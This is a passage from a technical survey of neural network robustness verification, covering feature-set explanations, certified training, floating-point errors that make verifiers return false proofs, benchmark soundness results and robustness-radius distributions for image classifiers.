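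*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees features in batches by using the verifier's bounds, not only its yes-or-no answers. For each rival class, linear bound propagation gives a formula w·x′ + b that never exceeds the predicted class's lead over that rival. Because the formula is linear, the most that moving several features can lower it is the sum of the most that moving each one alone can. A set of features can therefore be free together if, for every rival, this sum is less than the formula's value at the original input.

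In the running example at ε = 0.5, with every feature free, the straight-line bound on score B gives

margin ≥ 0.673 − (loss from x1) − (loss from x2) − (loss from x3)

with losses of at most 0.269, 0.5 and 0.231. Freeing x1 and x3 costs 0.5, which is within the budget, and adding x2 would bring the total to 1. One bound computation therefore yields {x2}, which is minimal at this ε.

This is the same calculation as for additive networks, except that the drops there were exact. With two classes, freeing the features with the smallest drops first gives the largest batch the bound allows. With more classes, the total drop has a separate limit for each rival class, and finding the largest batch becomes an NP-hard knapsack problem. FAME instead uses a greedy rule that computes the share of each rival's limit a feature would use and picks the feature whose largest share is smallest. In single-round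 tests, this rule produced sets within about nine features of the optimum on average and ran 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver.

The bound comes from a region in which every candidate may move, so it can be very loose. If the budget is already negative at the original input, the method can free nothing. FAME therefore also computes bounds for regions in which at most m of the remaining features may move at once. Over the full range [0, 1], for instance, the first ReLU in the example can be inactive if x1 and x2 both fall, but it is always active if only one feature moves. The procedure is:

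1. For each m, compute the bounds and greedily select a batch of at most m features.
2. Free the largest batch found.
3. Recompute the bounds with those features free, and repeat until no batch passes.
4. Test the remaining features one at a time with the same kind of bound.

The printed pseudocode has two errors. First, each round starts with an empty batch and checks only the costs of the new features, although the features freed earlier can still vary. In the example at ε = 0.5, the second round would free x2 because its cost, 0.5, is below the full budget of 0.673. The program would then return the empty set, which is not sufficient. Second, the size check admits one feature more than m. The batch certificate is correct if it includes every free feature.

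With that correction, the set is guaranteed to be sufficient, and the chosen bounds do not allow any single further feature to be freed. Boumazouza and colleagues call such a set an abstract minimal explanation, though it is not necessarily minimal. In the example, linear bounds over the full range allow only one of x1 and x3 to be freed, so FAME returns two features even though {x2} is sufficient.

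To measure the distance from a minimal set, Boumazouza and colleagues first ran an attack to confirm as many of the remaining features as possible, then passed the unconfirmed ones to VeriX+ with Marabou. The table gives average set sizes, with times in seconds, on small networks from earlier VeriX+ work.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME bounds only | Unconfirmed after attack | After VeriX+ refinement |
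|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (13.9) | 225 (8.8) | 44 | 224 (13.7) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (56.7) | 122 (5.6) | 104 | 114 (33.8) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 (56.2) | 333 (5.3) | 12 | 333 (9.3) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 (185.0) | 322 (7.4) | 220 | 322 (138.1) |

The unconfirmed counts, such as 44 and 104, are a worst case for the distance to minimality, though the paper presents them as the distance itself. On average, the refinement removed fewer than nine features per set on the convolutional MNIST network and less than one on the others. If Marabou decided its queries, the sets found from the bounds alone were nearly minimal.

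On three of the four networks, FAME's unrefined sets were also smaller than the sets from VeriX+ alone, which is possible because the two methods free features in different orders. The fully connected traffic-sign network is an exception to the paper's claim that FAME consistently gives smaller sets. For the same network, the paper reports an average set size of 243 features after one round and 333 after all rounds. Later rounds can only shrink the set, so either the two averages cover different images or one of them is wrong.

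The largest network FAME was tested on was ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, at ε = 2/255. VeriX+ with Marabou timed out or ran out of memory on it. A single round of FAME freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a GPU, so recomputing the bounds clearly matters on a deeper network. The paper also reports that the full procedure freed 241 pixels, which again cannot refer to the same images. ResNet-2B has only a few thousand ReLUs, far fewer than the 230,000 in the 7-layer network on which De Palma and colleagues ran FaVeX, though that network has no residual blocks and was specially trained.

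### Networks trained to be verifiable

Certified training is another way to avoid undecided answers when the network can still be chosen. Ordinary training lowers the error at the training inputs. Certified training computes a lower bound on the margin over a ball around each training input and adjusts the weights to raise that bound. This trains the network to keep its predictions stable and the bounds tight.

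These aims can conflict, because a change that makes a network easier to verify can also make it less robust. In the running example, interval bounds are loose because x1 appears in both scores. Suppose training removes x1 from score B, which becomes ReLU(x3 − 0.2). The scores at (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) don't change, and the two scores no longer share a feature, so the interval bound on the margin is exact. The certified radius rises from 0.283 to 0.35, but the true radius falls from 0.475 to 0.35 because lowering x1 no longer lowers both scores. Certified training often reduces ordinary accuracy too.

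The experiments with FaVeX suggest how much such training can help. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods could compute minimal sets only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, but FaVeX proved that about 327 of the 784 pixels could be free at once on the 7-layer MNIST network. This comparison is not controlled, because nobody ran FaVeX on the same architecture after ordinary training. Even with robust training, 249 pixels remained undecided at ε = 0.25, slightly above the training radius of 0.2. Boumazouza and colleagues add that on complex tasks such as ImageNet, even robustly trained models may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels.

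### Sets that hold with high probability

The last option is to accept a weaker guarantee. A probabilistic sufficient set keeps the prediction with at least a chosen probability p when the freed features take random values. The result depends on the distribution chosen for those values.

If the freed features in the running example are uniform on [0, 1], then with {x1} fixed, the prediction changes when x3 is at least x2 + 0.25, which happens with probability 0.281. The prediction therefore holds with probability 0.719, so {x1} passes at p = 0.7, although (0.8, 0, 1) is a counterexample. With nothing fixed, the prediction holds with probability 0.578, so the empty set fails.

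Sampling can estimate the probability that the prediction changes, for a network of any size. If 1,000 independent samples all keep the prediction, that probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A search that makes 784 such tests must divide the 5% allowance for error among them to keep 95% confidence overall, which raises the upper bound on each probability to about 1%.

The user gives up the guarantee about every input. A region that makes up a millionth of the volume hardly affects the probability, but an attacker can aim for it. Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check the sets produced by two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS. On MNIST, 25% of the Anchors sets and 22% of the SIS sets were sufficient. The figures were 3% and 0% on CIFAR-10, and 17% and 6% on traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, compared with minutes or hours for the verified sets. Neither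 method guarantees that its sets are sufficient, but the results show how often it would be wrong to assume they are.

Monotonicity is also lost, because fixing another feature can turn a set that passes into one that fails. The same network also predicts class A at the input (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). This prediction holds with probability 0.578 if no features are fixed, but only 0.345 if x1 is fixed at 0.1, because a low x1 makes the prediction easier to change. Without monotonicity, a single pass of the deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal set, and a binary search over groups can miss features.

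When only a few features are freed, splitting their ranges can prove a lower bound on the probability that the prediction holds, without sampling. Interval bounds could not decide whether {x2} is sufficient at the original input. Halving the ranges of x1 and x3 gives four equal parts. Interval bounds prove a margin of at least 0.15 in both parts where x3 is at most 0.5, but are inconclusive in the other two. The prediction therefore holds with probability at least one half under the uniform distribution. Further splits would raise this bound, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of freed features, so only the sampled estimate remains practical for images.

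## Checking the verifier's answers

A user can easily check a counterexample by confirming that the fixed features are unchanged and that no freed feature has moved farther than allowed, then running the network on it once. Every certified lower bound and every sufficient set depends on a "robust" answer, which covers infinitely many inputs, so running the network on individual inputs cannot confirm it. The user must either trust the verifier or obtain a proof that another program can check.

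A wrong "robust" answer usually has one of three causes. The verifier may contain a programming error, its arithmetic may round a bound the wrong way, or the network's scores in use may differ slightly from those given by the formulas the verifier analysed.

### How rounding decides a close query

In the running example, the exact margin reaches zero at ε = 0.475, for instance at the input (0.325, 0.425, 0.1). A tie counts as a change, so the correct answer is "counterexample". But computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. Suppose a program computes the first two features as 0.8 − 0.475 and 0.9 − 0.475, and then evaluates the margin:

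| Arithmetic | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 0 | tie |
| 32-bit | 0 | tie |
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | class A |

The more precise format gives the wrong result here. 64-bit numbers store 0.8 and 0.9 as slightly too large and 0.475 as slightly too small, and these errors add up to a positive margin. If the user enters 0.325 and 0.425 directly, the same 64-bit program finds a tie.

A radius search ends with queries close to the point where the margin is zero, and rounding errors accumulate over the many operations in a large network. Rounding can therefore change the answers to these queries, even though the answer at exactly 0.475 is not needed in practice.

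### Rounding errors on trained networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point errors can make a complete verifier wrong about an ordinary trained network. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer programming tool of Tjeng and colleagues, on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST (ε = 0.1) and one for CIFAR-10 (ε = 2/255). They took 32 images from each dataset and darkened each one until MIPVerify only just returned "robust". Then they searched within ε of each darkened image for an input that the network misclassified when run in PyTorch. They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch.

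The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Depending on the software, it succeeded for 6 to 25 of the 32 images on CIFAR-10 and for 1 to 7 on MNIST. The highest count, 25, came from the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the alternatives but has larger rounding errors. The failures are weak evidence of safety, because in some of them MIPVerify timed out before the search got close enough to the boundary.

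Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary queries. But the last queries of a radius search are also borderline, and the certified lower bound comes from one of them.

Loose bounds give some protection against rounding error, because a bound that is too low by more than the error cannot yield a false proof. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard did get CROWN to return a false "robust", but only on a network whose weights they had chosen for that purpose.

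To allow for numerical error, one might verify the network at ε = 0.1 but claim a radius of only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that the error could exceed this gap, especially if someone designed the network to magnify the error. They are right if the user needs a guarantee, but for a network that the user trained, claiming a slightly smaller radius is still an easy precaution.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the verifier's own solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity repeated this attack on current tools in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). Three of the eight verifier set-ups with a usable result (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly) wrongly returned "robust". Szász and colleagues attribute this to these tools' use of optimisation, and add that sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have this weakness.

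### Hidden counterexamples

Programming errors in a verifier are hard to detect when it returns "robust" for a query that no other tool can settle, because there is no other answer to compare with. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no participant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

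In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of queries with known counterexamples. They trained small networks to give the wrong class at chosen inputs and the right class at the inputs an attack tried. They kept a counterexample only if two strong attacks failed to find it, one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks where they measured this distance, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

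They tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query, and three of them returned false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small patch of values by its mean. One of these networks had nine hidden counterexamples. When splitting on neurons, both verifiers returned "robust" for all nine queries. When splitting input ranges, they did so for six and three.
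- The 2023 version of Marabou failed on all ten queries for a network with tanh activations, and on 19 of 20 for two vision transformers.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither supported the transformers. No verifier failed on the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional networks without pooling, the kinds that most radius and feature-set experiments use.

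Zhou and colleagues traced the pooling errors to auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. The library treated every pooling window as moving by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when a window did not. The developers have since fixed this. Both verifiers gave the same wrong answers because they shared this code, so comparing two verifiers can miss an error.

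### Errors in the competitions

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it as proof. The table gives the number of incorrect results in the main tracks of 2025 and 2026, from the reports of Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool did not take part.

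| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

Vibecheck, Bright and n2v had no incorrect results in 2026.

These counts include both false proofs and cases where a tool reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Agate, an early prototype, received no credit for any counterexample, so missing or invalid counterexamples probably explain many of its 955 errors. The errors are also concentrated in a few benchmarks. In 2026, 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors came from one language-processing benchmark, where it solved 963 of the 1,080 queries correctly and still scored zero. The other eight came from a 60-query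 edition of SoundnessBench.

α,β-CROWN's only error also came from SoundnessBench, where it solved the other 59 queries, 45 of them by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and made no errors. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the verifiers had found hardly any of the hidden counterexamples on most types of network, so the best tools have clearly become better at this.

The two columns for 2025 differ because the organisers discovered that a network can give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware. The exact check accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' own machines. The second check allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so it accepted more counterexamples. These additional counterexamples turned 433 accepted "robust" answers into errors, 382 of them from SobolBox.

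The larger counts are not necessarily fairer. Ladner and colleagues point out that relaxing the constraints by a tolerance can introduce a counterexample to a query that had none, so two tools can give opposite answers and both be right. For 2026, the organisers therefore required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output earns points, but it cannot prove another tool wrong.

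A user can apply the same rule when a counterexample seems to contradict an earlier proof. If the prediction clearly changes, the proof was wrong. If the two scores are almost equal, rounding could explain the disagreement, and the query is best treated as undecided.

### Idealised and deployed networks

Even a verifier without errors normally analyses an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, so its result can depend on the order of additions. In 64-bit arithmetic with ordinary rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because rounding loses the 1, but gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. The order depends on the hardware, the library and the number of inputs processed at once, and it can vary from run to run on parallel hardware.

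Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the idealised network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Interval arithmetic always encloses the exact result of a sum, but a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a result outside the interval.

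To test this, they altered an MNIST network so that it behaves normally in some computing environments and misclassifies images in others. Where the altered behaviour appeared, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. One version, run in PyTorch on the same GPU, had 0.11% accuracy when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten at a time.

They then asked ten verifier set-ups to check four kinds of altered network on 100 images. A set-up passed only if it never returned "robust":

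| What triggers the altered behaviour | Set-ups that passed |
|---|---|
| numerical precision | 0 of 10 |
| order of additions, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| order of additions, harder | 4 of 10 |
| order of additions, hardest | 0 of 10 |

The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so the last row shows a gap in the guarantee, not an observed failure. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, since nobody can easily list every order that a complex system might use.

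An attacker builds these networks, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything similar. If a network comes from an untrusted source, a "robust" answer about its idealised version may be no evidence that the version that runs is robust. The two versions of a network that the user trained should differ only by ordinary rounding errors, which matter when the margin is very small.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They suggest that bound propagation could be practically sound in an environment where the order of operations never varies, if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as that environment.

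### How one false answer spreads

In a radius search, a false "robust" answer raises the lower bound above the true radius ε*. Every later trial uses a larger ε, so every correct answer is a counterexample, and the upper bound moves down towards the false lower bound. The search ends with a narrow interval that looks normal but doesn't contain ε*.

Suppose the verifier wrongly returns "robust" at ε = 0.486 in the example. With an upper bound of 0.5, the next trial is at 0.493. If the verifier then returns the counterexample (0.32, 0.42, 0.1), the error is obvious, because this point is only 0.48 from the original input and lies inside the region just certified as robust. If it instead returns (0.31, 0.41, 0.1), at distance 0.49, the counterexample lies outside that region and doesn't reveal the error.

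A quick test that doesn't need the verifier can still reveal the error. It moves the counterexample in a straight line towards the original input, runs the network at each step, and finds the closest point where the prediction still differs from the original one. Starting from (0.31, 0.41, 0.1), it finds a point at distance 0.475, well below the supposed lower bound. The test also gives a better upper bound. It can miss an error if the line doesn't pass through a closer counterexample, so passing it doesn't prove that the lower bound is correct.

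In a feature-set search, a false "robust" answer frees a feature that should have stayed fixed. The prediction can then change with the features already freed, so every later query has a counterexample, whichever feature it tests. If the verifier answers those queries correctly, the search frees no more features. The returned set is not sufficient, and it can also include unnecessary features.

Suppose the algorithm tries to free x1, x2 and x3 in that order, with freed features ranging over [0, 1]. It frees x1, then frees x2 because the verifier gives a wrong answer. When the algorithm tests x3, the verifier might return (0, 0, 0.6). The network predicts class B there, so the algorithm keeps x3 fixed and returns {x3}, which is not sufficient.

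Resetting the feature under test to its original value reveals the error. Resetting x3 gives (0, 0, 0.1), where the prediction is still class B. The verifier had just certified the region containing this point, so its earlier answer must have been false. If all earlier answers are correct, resetting the tested feature always restores the original prediction. In a search over groups, one resets the whole group. If undecided features also vary, one resets those too.

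This test takes one run per counterexample and is worth building into the search. It can expose a false "robust" answer, but passing it doesn't prove the answers correct. The verifier could have returned (0.5, 0.5, 1) instead, where class B wins by 0.25. Resetting x3 would then restore class A, and the test would miss the error. If the last "robust" answer of the search is the false one, there may be no later counterexample to test.

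If the verifier wrongly closes a branch and saves it as a learned conflict, later queries that reuse it inherit the error, even if their own calculations are correct. Restarting from the leaves of an old search tree is safer because the verifier computes a new bound for every leaf.

### Auditing the result

Checking every answer would take as long as the search itself. Fortunately, the final result depends on only a few of them.

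Auditing a radius requires a proof at the certified lower bound, which covers all smaller radii, and a run of the network to confirm the counterexample that gave the upper bound. In the example, these would be a proof at ε = 0.473 and a run on (0.32, 0.42, 0.1). The other trials only helped to find these two values, so it doesn't matter whether their answers were right.

For a feature set, the audit needs one proof for the final set and one run for each fixed feature:

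- The proof shows that the prediction holds when all the features outside the set are free. Each earlier "robust" answer was about a smaller region inside this one, so the same proof covers them all.
- Each run confirms the counterexample saved for one fixed feature. As shown earlier, these counterexamples remain valid for the final set, so together the runs confirm that it is minimal.

Auditing {x1, x3} requires a proof that the prediction holds with x1 and x3 fixed, and runs of the network on (0, 0, 0.1) and (0.8, 0, 1). The first run shows that x1 must stay fixed, and the second shows the same for x3. A search that tests 784 pixels one by one and keeps 71 fixed relies on 713 "robust" answers and 71 counterexamples, but auditing its result takes only one proof and 71 runs. If a feature stays fixed because the verifier was undecided, there is no counterexample to run, so the audit cannot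 show that the feature is necessary.

If a group search skips the test of a single feature because a larger group has already failed, the program has to save the counterexample for that group. The runs should use the deployed software where possible, so that any change of prediction is one the network in use actually makes. The comparison with the original input should allow no tolerance. Jia and Rinard, for example, checked the limits in both 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

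The simplest way to check the proof is to send the same query to a second verifier that shares no bound-computing code with the first. If the first verifier ran a separate query for each rival class, the second has to cover every one of those classes. A long attack on the same region is also useful, but it can only refute the answer.

The query for the final set is usually among the hardest "robust" queries in the search, because its region contains all the others. If the second verifier cannot decide it, the user can try the set from a few steps earlier, when fewer features were free. That set is larger, but once the second verifier confirms it, its sufficiency no longer depends on the first verifier's answers. Similarly, if a radius of 0.473 is too hard to confirm, the second verifier may still be able to confirm 0.446.

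### Proofs that another program can check

A second verifier may also have errors. A stronger check is a proof certificate, which records why each branch of the search contains no counterexample. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to obtain one from a verifier that solves linear programs. The certificate is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each internal node is a split into cases, and each leaf contains a proof that its constraints have no solution. The tree can also contain lemmas, such as tighter bounds on a neuron's value, which hold at a node and at all nodes below it.

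The proof at a leaf is a list of multipliers. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement, a result known as Farkas's lemma. The proof that {x2} is sufficient shows how this works. Assume that score B is at least as high as score A somewhere in the region. A lemma states that the ReLU in score A is always active, since its input is x1 + 0.4 and x1 is at least 0. Score A is then x1 + 0.15, and there are two leaves:

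- If the ReLU in score B is inactive, the assumption becomes x1 + 0.15 ≤ 0. Adding 0 ≤ x1 gives 0.15 ≤ 0.
- If it is active, the assumption becomes x1 + 0.15 ≤ x1 + x3 − 1. Adding x3 ≤ 1 gives 0.15 ≤ 0 again.

All the multipliers are 1 here. The checker confirms that each inequality belongs to the query or to its branch, adds the inequalities, and checks that the leaves cover every case. It doesn't have to search. It can also calculate with exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot affect its result.

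According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), verifiers are large programs written for speed, and proving them correct is usually infeasible. The main benefit of certificates is that only the much simpler checker has to be correct. Marabou can produce certificates for several piecewise-linear activation functions, but its checker is part of Marabou, so an error in code shared by the verifier and the checker could go undetected. The paper argues for a checker written in a functional programming language, where developers can formally prove that the checker never accepts a false certificate.

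Certificates take time and memory to produce and check. The verifier must record multipliers for every leaf and a justification for every lemma, and the checker must go through them all. The time and memory needed grow with the search tree, and some queries may have no short proof.

Certificates often contain unnecessary lemmas, because the verifier stores lemmas as it derives them, before it is clear which ones the proof will need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that first traces which lemmas the proof uses. It then reduces the earlier lemmas that each one depends on to a minimal subset, so the checker can skip the rest.

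The audit saves much more computation. During a feature-set search, the verifier may return "robust" hundreds of times, but only the answer for the final set needs a certificate. The user can run the search with the fastest verifier and then recheck the final set with one that produces proofs. This works only if the second verifier is fast enough to solve that query. Developers also have to build proof production into each verifier separately. VNN-COMP does not yet require it, though the organisers describe proofs for "robust" answers as a longer-term goal.

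### What a checked proof leaves open

A certificate covers only the reasoning that its format can express. Bassan and colleagues speed up feature-set searches by verifying a smaller network instead of the original, but a certificate for the smaller network does not prove that the smaller network's outputs enclose those of the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that existing proof-producing verifiers do not support this kind of reasoning. They propose a two-part proof, with one part for the smaller network's property and one for its relation to the original, and call the work preliminary. Until such tools mature, it is simpler to run the final query on the original network.

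The checker also accepts the query as given, so it cannot catch a mistake such as entering ε in the wrong units.

A proof about exact real arithmetic doesn't automatically apply to the deployed network, which rounds its calculations. But if rounding can change the margin by at most η, whatever the order of operations, a proof that the exact margin always exceeds η also covers the deployed network.

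For the running example, η is easy to find. Computing the two scores takes five additions and subtractions, and no intermediate result is larger than 2, so each operation in 32-bit arithmetic adds an error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The total error is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, so requiring a margin above 10⁻⁶ is more than enough. This reduces the largest certifiable radius by only 5 × 10⁻⁷. At ε = 0.473, the smallest margin is 0.004, so the result also holds for the deployed network.

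A proven value of η is much harder to obtain for a large network. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that nobody had applied existing error analysis methods to calculations with millions of operations. A verifier can instead account for rounding in its bounds by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and by allowing for the deployed software's rounding errors. Those allowances depend on how the software computes each layer, so switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a lower precision can invalidate the guarantee.

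Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem, because the deployed network would still round. Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network. If all weights and neuron values are multiples of fixed step sizes, and the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the software can remove the error by rounding each result to the nearest allowed value. The verifier and the deployed network then compute exactly the same function. However, this makes the network coarser, and Jia and Rinard point out that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

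## Using radii and feature sets

A proven radius describes one network around one input, and a sufficient set describes one prediction. The proofs alone are not enough evidence for the broader conclusions users usually want to draw: that one network is more robust than another, that a prediction deserves trust, or that the network relied on the right part of an image.

### Comparing networks by their radii

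Papers usually compare networks by robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which a network is robust at one fixed ε. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a radius for every input and compares the distributions of these radii. A distribution gives the robust accuracy at every ε, which is the share of inputs whose radius is larger than ε.

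They used 12 fully connected MNIST networks that are common in verification research, with the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and left out any image that a network misclassified. On the training images, two of the networks swap places as ε grows:

| ε | Robust accuracy of "net" | Robust accuracy of "relu_4_1024" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

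The second network has the highest median radius of the twelve, but also a few fragile images. Anyone who tests only at 0.012, a common choice in the literature, would prefer the first network, although the gap there is only about seven images. They would also miss that half of the first network's images fail at 0.04. Both rankings are correct, so the choice depends on how large the perturbations will be in use.

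Leaving out misclassified images can make an inaccurate network look better than it is. When Bosman and colleagues trained relu_4_1024 adversarially with PGD, its test accuracy was 78%, compared with 94% after ordinary training. The adversarially trained version therefore classifies more images both correctly and robustly only if the robust share of its correctly classified images is more than 1.2 times that of the ordinary version.

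The shape of the distribution matters for predicting the radii of new inputs. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Liu and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the radii themselves often follow a bell curve, with 25 of 34 networks passing their test. Bosman and colleagues say their result contradicts this, but Liu and colleagues tested different networks and used lower bounds from an incomplete verifier. Passing a test on about 100 values also shows only that the data don't clearly contradict the shape.

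The normal and log-normal distributions differ most for the least robust inputs. If the radii average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a normal distribution puts the lowest 5% below 0.007, while a log-normal one puts them below 0.016. The normal distribution also makes about 2% of the radii negative, which is impossible.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in radii between training and test images, and concluded that the training set is enough to assess a network's robustness. Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because with 100 images in each group, their test detects a difference only if the two cumulative distributions are about 19 percentage points apart at some radius. The ranking of images by radius also varied more between networks on test images, where the average rank correlation across pairs of networks was 0.39, compared with 0.55 on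 training images. An image that is fragile for one network may therefore be fairly robust for another.

### When the distribution is mostly lower bounds

Computing these distributions takes a lot of CPU time. On the 12 small networks, one radius took about three and a half CPU-hours on average when two queries ran in parallel, so 100 images took roughly 350 CPU-hours. On larger networks, many queries near the radius stay undecided, and the distribution then consists of certified lower bounds. The table shows some results on test images. The gap is the distance between the certified lower bound and the smallest ε with a known counterexample.

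| Network and training | Images with undecided queries in the gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024 (MNIST), ordinary | 19% | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 (MNIST), PGD | 31% | 0.003 |
| 7×1024 (GTSRB), ordinary | 63% | 0.010 |
| 7×1024 (GTSRB), PGD | 85% | 0.029 |
| convMedG (MNIST), ordinary | 78% | 0.016 |
| convMedG (MNIST), PGD at 0.1 | 99% | 0.053 |

Adversarial training raised the radii in most cases but also made them harder to determine. Comparing networks by their lower bounds can therefore rank a more robust network below a less robust one, because its queries are harder to prove. Most of the distributions after adversarial training failed the test for log-normality, but on the larger networks the test used lower bounds that may be far from the radii, so those results are weaker evidence of how the radii are distributed.

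Comparing networks by both bounds is safer. At a given ε, a network's true robust accuracy is at least the share of inputs proved robust at ε and at most the share with no known counterexample at ε. One network is certainly more robust on these inputs at that ε if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. If the ranges overlap, the ranking is unknown.

### Choosing a quantile instead of ε

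In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues summarise a distribution of robustness radii by a low quantile. Their robustness margin is the perturbation size that all but a permitted share σ of the inputs withstand. This margin is a perturbation size, unlike the margin between two scores. With σ = 0.05, the network is robust to perturbations of that size on 95% of the inputs it classifies correctly.

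They argue that engineers already know how to choose an acceptable failure rate, whereas choosing ε takes expertise in verification. That is an advantage, but the ranking still depends on the failure rate chosen. At σ = 0.05, the two networks from the first table tie, although one has a clearly higher median.

The quantile comes from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. One method sorts the radii and uses the binomial distribution to pick two of them as the ends of the interval. With 200 radii, the 95% interval for σ = 0.05 runs from the 5th smallest to the 17th smallest. With fewer than 72 radii, the formula puts the lower end at the smallest radius. The true quantile is below the smallest of n radii with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for ten radii and 36% for 20, so the interval from such a small sample is far less reliable than its nominal 95%. This fits Kielhöfer and colleagues'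 finding that the method often declares a false winner with fewer than 20 radii.

The other method assumes that the radii follow a log-normal distribution and estimates the quantile from the mean and spread of their logarithms. In tests on three MNIST networks, it needed about 100 radii to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, while the sorting method needed at least 200. One of the networks had failed the log-normality test in the earlier study, but the estimates still agreed with those from 850 radii. Three small networks are too few to show that this holds generally, and the results after adversarial training give reason to doubt it.

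Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding radii until the two confidence intervals no longer overlap. Checking after every new radius makes it more likely that the intervals will separate by chance, although requiring no overlap between two 95% intervals partly offsets this risk. Choosing a few checkpoints in advance is safer.

A single figure for a network can also hide classes on which the network is less robust. In 2024, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the radius distributions of different digits differed significantly in most cases. If one class matters more than the others, such as stop signs, its radii need a separate distribution.

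### A runway classifier

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of search to an image classifier that Airbus is developing for use during aircraft taxiing. They tested its robustness to noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and some combinations of these. They used monotonicity and the answers to earlier queries to reduce the number of queries by nearly 60%.

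They conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. For any network, the radius for noise can't exceed the other two when measured by the largest change to a pixel, because independent noise can reproduce any change in brightness or contrast of the same size. The size of the difference is the useful information, because it depends on the network. Separate radii for noise and brightness are easier for an engineer to compare with what a camera does on a real runway than a single radius for all perturbations.

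### Screening inputs by radius

Liu and colleagues proposed using radii while a network is running. They observed that correctly classified inputs have larger radii on average than misclassified ones, and much larger radii than inputs produced by strong attacks. A program could therefore reject any input whose certified radius is below a threshold. This check takes one query to an incomplete verifier per input.

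The table shows the share of inputs rejected, out of 100 of each kind, on a convolutional MNIST network. HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the network's outputs.

| Threshold | Correct | Misclassified | Fast gradient, ε = 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

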